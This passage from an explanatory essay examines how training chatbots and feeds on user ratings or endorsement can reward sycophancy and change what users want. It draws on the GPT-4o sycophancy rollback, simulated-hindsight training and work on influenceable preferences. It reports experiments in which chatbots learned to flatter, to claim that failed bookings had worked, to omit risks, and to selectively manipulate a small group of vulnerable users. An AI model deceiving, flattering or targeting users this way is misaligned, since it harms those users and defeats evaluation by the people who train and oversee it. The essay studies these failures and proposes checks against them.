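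The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might like a fair-minded chatbot much better than one that condemns them. The researchers also collected the ratings right after the conversation, before users had faced consequences such as losing a friend because they didn't apologize. But people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so they can't be relied on to notice flattery and rate it lower.

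### How ratings helped to spoil an update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy back.

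A useful extra signal can outweigh the main one if it counts for too much of the total. In an invented example, the main signal gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If ratings make up a tenth of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.67 to 0.53. If they make up four tenths, the flattering reply wins by 0.62 to 0.58, even though its score on the main signal is still lower.

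Before the release, OpenAI had also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' and later called this the wrong decision. The user test could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the problem.

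The account doesn't show how much of the failure was due to ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but not with the false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' data, which could leave a user satisfied for years.

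Most developers don't train on raw ratings alone, and commonly use a preference model, which learns from people's comparisons of replies and then scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting the top-scoring reply from a larger number barely changed how often it was disempowering. Sometimes a disempowering reply scored highest even though a better one was available. A preference model of this kind may therefore avoid the worst effects of raw ratings, but it doesn't correct the problem.

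### Asking after the outcome

People may give better answers once they know how things turned out, but waiting to ask them is slow, and letting them act on bad advice in order to learn from it is hard to defend. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome instead. A language model plays a customer who talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. The model playing the customer rates the chatbot only after a simulation shows whether the product met the customer's needs.

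To see why the order matters, suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none on sale has it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase at most 1 if it meets the need and −1 if it doesn't, and they score buying nothing at 0.

- **Rating before the outcome.** The chatbot claims that a set has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true. She expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, so she rates the lie above an honest answer worth 0.
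- **Rating after a simulated outcome.** Suppose the simulator is wrong 20% of the time and shows her a set that works. The lie then earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6 on average, and the honest answer wins.

The simulator can be imperfect. In this example, lying raises the chatbot's score only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. But the simulator must ignore the chatbot's claims, so that the chatbot can't improve its score by making them more persuasive.

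Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for products that had to meet given requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1)** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
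| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots pleased people about equally at first, so an early rating would have shown almost no difference between them. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product, which is more convincing than a questionnaire about guilt. The approach also covers some deception that customers would otherwise miss, because they learn the truth before rating.

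The experiment used small models, and a shopping task is about as favourable as a test could be, because the customer has one clear requirement and a table of product features shows whether she got it. There is no such table for a month with a companion chatbot, so a simulator would have to predict whether the user ended up lonelier, saw less of her friends or was glad of the company. Researchers can't yet predict these things reliably for real people. If the simulator predicted without good evidence that such months usually end well, training would reward the chatbot for providing them.

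### Writing the standard down

A developer can also decide in advance how a chatbot should treat people and train it on that decision. Anthropic does this with a constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave and why. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible replies, and the company trains later versions on it. A model therefore judges replies against a written standard, whereas a user might favor a reply because it told her she was right.

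A written standard can cover engagement and reliance, which ratings handle badly, without requiring the user to notice a problem first. In a statement about keeping advertising out of Claude, Anthropic notes that the most useful conversation might be a short one. A standard could therefore require a chatbot not to prolong a conversation once the user has what she needs. It could also allow the chatbot to translate menus for her as often as she likes, but require it to encourage other company if she has nobody else to talk to.

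The weakness of a rule is that the people who write it may be wrong about what is good for a particular person. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", which is in tension with any rule that discourages something a user has thought about and wants. A contented user who knows what her chatbot is might reasonably resent being told to make friends. The rule on reliance is easier to defend if it requires the chatbot to ask what she wants from their conversations and remember her answer.

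Training may also fail to produce the behaviour a rule describes. Anthropic warns readers of the gap between its intentions and how Claude behaves. In Sharma and colleagues' test, general aims such as helpfulness and honesty did not lead the preference model to avoid disempowering replies. A rule probably has to name the behaviour, and the developer has to test for it separately. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company's required pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

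### What companies could use now

For feeds, the item-level survey is the best signal already in wide use. Suppose a platform has 100 million daily users who each see 100 items, and it asks about one item in every 10,000. The average user gets a question once every 100 days. Even if only 5% of people respond, the platform collects 50,000 answers a day. It could ask some of the same questions the next morning, when the viewer knows what she gave up for the session, and train a second model on those answers. Predictions of regret from phone records alone are still too unreliable to replace surveys.

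Platforms can also use written requests now, though more to serve the people who want to make them than to collect data about everyone. A platform should give these requests substantial weight when a user makes them in advance and keeps to them. Classifiers can demote hostile or inaccurate content without first collecting anyone's opinion. Well-being surveys are too insensitive to train on, but they are worth running once or twice a year to test major changes, with enough people to detect harm to small groups.

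Chatbot developers have fewer good options. Thumbs-up ratings favour flattery too much to serve as a reward without a strong check. A thumbs-down is more useful, since OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong, but somebody has to check whether the answer was bad or was true but unwelcome. Developers could ask a random sample of users a week later whether the advice had worked out, which would reach people who never press either button. Simulated hindsight is promising for purchases, bookings and other tasks whose outcomes a program can check. For companionship, a specific written rule with its own tests is the most practical choice at present.

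None of these signals measures reflective endorsement directly, because none ensures that a person has the relevant facts and time to think. A company could find out how close they come by studying a small panel. It might show 400 users a record of their past month, tell them what the product is designed to do, and ask them twice, a week apart, whether they would choose the same month again. With that many people, it could estimate a correlation of 0.2 between their answers and one of these signals to within about 0.1 either way. That is precise enough for the company to discard a signal that has little to do with what people endorse, before training a feed or chatbot on it.

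## How training on endorsement can change what people endorse

Suppose a company asks 1,000 users of a companion chatbot whether they would choose the same month with it again, and 60% say yes. The company trains the chatbot to raise that number, and six months later 75% say yes. The chatbot may have improved, but it may also be that different people answered, or that the same people came to approve of something they used to reject.

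### Three ways to get from 60% to 75%

In the best case, the new version is better for users. Of the 400 who said no, 150 disliked how late the conversations ran. The new version wraps up the conversation when a user has said she wants to sleep, so these 150 now say yes, raising the total from 600 to 750 out of 1,000.

The score can also rise without anyone changing their mind. If 200 of the dissatisfied users leave, the company gets 600 yes answers from the remaining 800, which is also 75%.

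Or the users' standards may change. Suppose 150 of the people who said no were comparing the chatbot with evenings they used to spend with friends. The new version is no better as company, but it keeps agreeing that their friends are demanding and unreliable. After a few months these users no longer miss their friends, so they say yes. Something like this may already happen, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattering chatbots can make other people seem like harder work.

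The score alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The company could learn more by showing users a record of the first month and asking them about it again.

| What happened | Users who would choose the latest month | Same users on the first month, asked now | Same users on the first month, asked then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot improved** | 75% of 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| **Dissatisfied users left** | 75% of 800 | 75% | 75% |
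| **Standards changed** | 75% of 1,000 | 75% | 60% |

People give a different answer about the same month only if their standards have changed. Real answers would be harder to interpret, because users who have got used to a better chatbot may judge the old one more harshly. A changed standard isn't always worse, since some of the 150 may have had friends who really were unreliable.

Meta ran into a related problem when it trained its chatbot partly to earn heart reactions from real users (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). People gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often as a pleasant conversation was ending. The version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary version. It had learned to steer conversations towards the point where people tend to give hearts, saying "bye" in 2.8% of its messages instead of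 0.72% and asking about half as many follow-up questions.

The farewells explain little of the 28% rise in hearts, though. Messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so two more of them in every hundred messages would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Although people liked the replies more, the chatbot's score on the company's own measure of helpfulness, which came from a model of expert judgements, fell by 16%.

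### Which self should judge

Better data can't settle what to do when a person's standards change. Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a case like this to ask whether the assistant should serve the earlier Alice or the later one. The question is harder if the assistant can influence her. An assistant that maximizes her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her health worries than by encouraging her to eat well, and she may end up truly satisfied.

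Most training methods use one fixed function to score each action. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action can score badly before the change and well after it.

In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who wants more. He scores a day of these videos at −100 in his original state and at 100 as a believer. If the first day converts him and a day without the videos scores 0, the total for three days of videos depends on which version of Bob scores each day.

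| Whose judgement counts | Three days of conspiracy videos | Three days without them | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he was at the start** | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Leaves him alone |
| **Bob as he is each day** | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Converts him |
| **Bob as he ends up** | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Converts him |

A survey at the end of the month records only the views Bob holds by then, which the system may have changed. A company that trains the system on that survey rewards it for changing his mind and ignores the objection he made on the first day.

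Relying on Bob's original judgement protects him here but fails in other cases. If he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him believing even if he begins to have doubts. A therapy chatbot that serves a client's initial preferences may encourage the unhealthy habits of thought he arrived with. Serving a person's earlier preferences can also make him miserable later. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes.

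Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find problems with all of them. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which rules out helping her develop better ones. Another lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well satisfied as if it had done nothing. That rule is safe, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction. Training a system to look just one step ahead removes slow forms of influence, but it favours clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later.

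We can't tell from the numbers alone which rule is right. If we replaced the conspiracy videos with operas that a listener hates at first and comes to love, the table would stay the same, but most people would side with the later self. Philosophers face the same difficulty with adaptive preferences.

### What chatbots learn from users they can influence

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce such influence in practice. The researchers took small chatbots that developers had already trained to be safe and repeatedly trained them further on user ratings. Language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

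Within a few rounds, the chatbots learned to encourage users' harmful wishes, agree with extreme political views, and say that failed bookings had worked. In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something risky. Those who did it enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users took the risk. This result comes closest to changing what people approve of, although Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic.

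The most worrying result came from an experiment in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to identify these users from details in their background and behaved well with nearly everyone else. An average score would barely change, since even if all of those users switched their answers from no to yes, a score of 60% would rise only to 62%.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce harm in conversations about personal problems, although it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

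The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Later studies provide some evidence from real users. Sharma and colleagues found that ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, so at least some people do reward a chatbot that misleads them. Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on real users' reactions, and it mostly became more cheerful and more likely to say goodbye. These changes are much milder, but the team didn't test whether the chatbot had changed anyone's beliefs or standards.

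Changes in real ratings over time are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions made up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The chatbot may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. The people giving ratings may also have changed. As chatbots make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

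### Judging events from the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems inevitably change what their users want. Instead of trying to prevent all influence, they ask which changes are acceptable. Their proposed system would estimate a person's well-being and try to increase it while staying within several limits. One of these is reflective endorsement:

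D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it. D measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back, which is high if she would have preferred some readily available change. ε is the most dissatisfaction the system is allowed to cause.

This limit works well for hard practice, since a player who dislikes most of her lessons can still be glad at the end of the year that she took them. It works badly for Bob because the videos produced his final preferences, so the system passes the test more easily the more thoroughly it converts him.

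Kanwal and Tran partly answer this objection with two other limits. The system must not move a person's preferences too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline, which might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching program, a human tutor. It also must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences. Together, these limits would probably protect Bob, whose preferences change sharply because of false claims.

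They would protect the chatbot users less well. Those users may drift away from their friends slowly enough to stay within the limit, and "my friends are demanding" is too much a matter of opinion to count as a factual error. Limiting the distance also treats good and bad changes alike, so learning to love opera could count toward the limit as much as learning to dislike one's friends. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that somebody still has to decide which changes are improvements. They also leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, so their proposal is more a way of stating the problem than a method a company could use now.

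### Answers that change without any influence

People's answers also change when nobody is trying to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports on 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. In each session they made 60 choices about which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. When a pair was repeated, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

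Suppose a tenth of the chatbot's users likewise give the opposite answer the second time, for no particular reason. Of the 600 who said yes, 60 switch to no, and of the 400 who said no, 40 switch to yes. The score falls from 60% to 58%, so random switching can't explain a rise to 75%. But the 40 new approvals would look like successes, and training on them would reward whatever the chatbot happened to say to those users.

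People who change their answers are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained models on the participants' choices, and the models' error rates were 5–16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. For the least consistent group, errors mostly grew over time. Updating the model more often would help if these people were revising their views, but not if they were answering carelessly.

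Other participants came to rely more on whichever fact about the patients they considered most important. They may have worked out what they cared about or been tired, and their choices alone can't show which. Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. A user who says "it stops when I need to sleep" is describing a better chatbot, while one who says "I've stopped expecting much from my friends" is describing a changed standard. People can be wrong about their reasons, as the participants in Lai and colleagues' email study were, but their answers would still give a company something to investigate.

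### Four safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep some surveys out of training and use them only as an independent check. After its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when tests on users looked good. A survey kept out of training is a useful check only if the company doesn't optimize for it in some other way. If a company builds twenty versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best survey result, it is still selecting for whatever raises the score, including the chatbot's influence on users. It should use the survey to reject bad versions without ranking the acceptable ones.

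An independent survey can't correct for changes in users' standards. A company might train a chatbot only to keep conversations going, and the chatbot might turn users against their friends along the way. Those users would then approve of it even in a survey that played no part in training.

Treating endorsement as a minimum requirement instead of a target reduces the incentive to change people's standards. The company might require 60% of users to endorse their month and give a version no extra credit for reaching 75%. Kanwal and Tran use endorsement in roughly this way. Han and colleagues suggest something similar for hearts, which would count only if a reply was already helpful enough. But a version that reaches 75% by serving people better gets no extra credit either.

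A floor that is part of the training reward also stops helping when the score drops below it. If endorsement falls to 55%, training will push it back up by whatever means is easiest, which may be influencing what users endorse. It is safer for people to check the score against the floor before a release and, if a version fails, find out why. They should check groups such as users who live alone separately, since a good average can hide a bad result for a small group.

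Asking people after a break from the product can show whether their approval depends on using it. If 75% of users endorse their month with a chatbot while they still talk to it every night, but only 62% do after four weeks away, habit or attachment may account for much of the difference. The break should last weeks, because habits fade slowly. The company should also invite users at random and pay them to take part, or it will hear mainly from people who already wanted to stop.

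Some changes outlast any break. Bob may still believe the conspiracy theories a month later, and a user who has lost touch with her friends won't get them back just by not using the chatbot. If she spends the month alone, she may endorse the chatbot more strongly than before. Her endorsement would be sincere, but it would partly reflect isolation that the chatbot helped cause.

Comparing users with people who have never had the product can detect lasting changes. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop with a system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. Nobody can observe both in one person, but a company could estimate the average difference by making a random group of new customers wait six months for the product. It could then show both groups a record of the same typical month and ask whether they would choose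 it.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to a chatbot for five minutes a day. Over the month, people's preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Kirk and colleagues likewise found greater demand for AI companionship after a month with a warmer chatbot. But everyone in Shi and colleagues' study used a chatbot, so it can't show how preferences would have developed without one.

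Such a difference shows that the product influenced people, but not that it harmed them. In shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to choose between a human and an AI listener, then assigned them one at random. People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it, even if they had first asked for a human. They may have learned that it was better than they expected. To test for this, a company could give the waiting group accurate information about the chatbot and a short trial. If they then approved of the typical month as often as regular users did, learning would probably explain the difference. If far fewer of them approved, longer use would probably have changed the regular users in some other way.

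With 400 people in each group, a company could easily detect a difference between 60% and 75%. But if the harm affected only 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, each group would contain about eight of them. To study those users, the company would need to recruit extra people who are isolated or easily led and analyse their answers separately.
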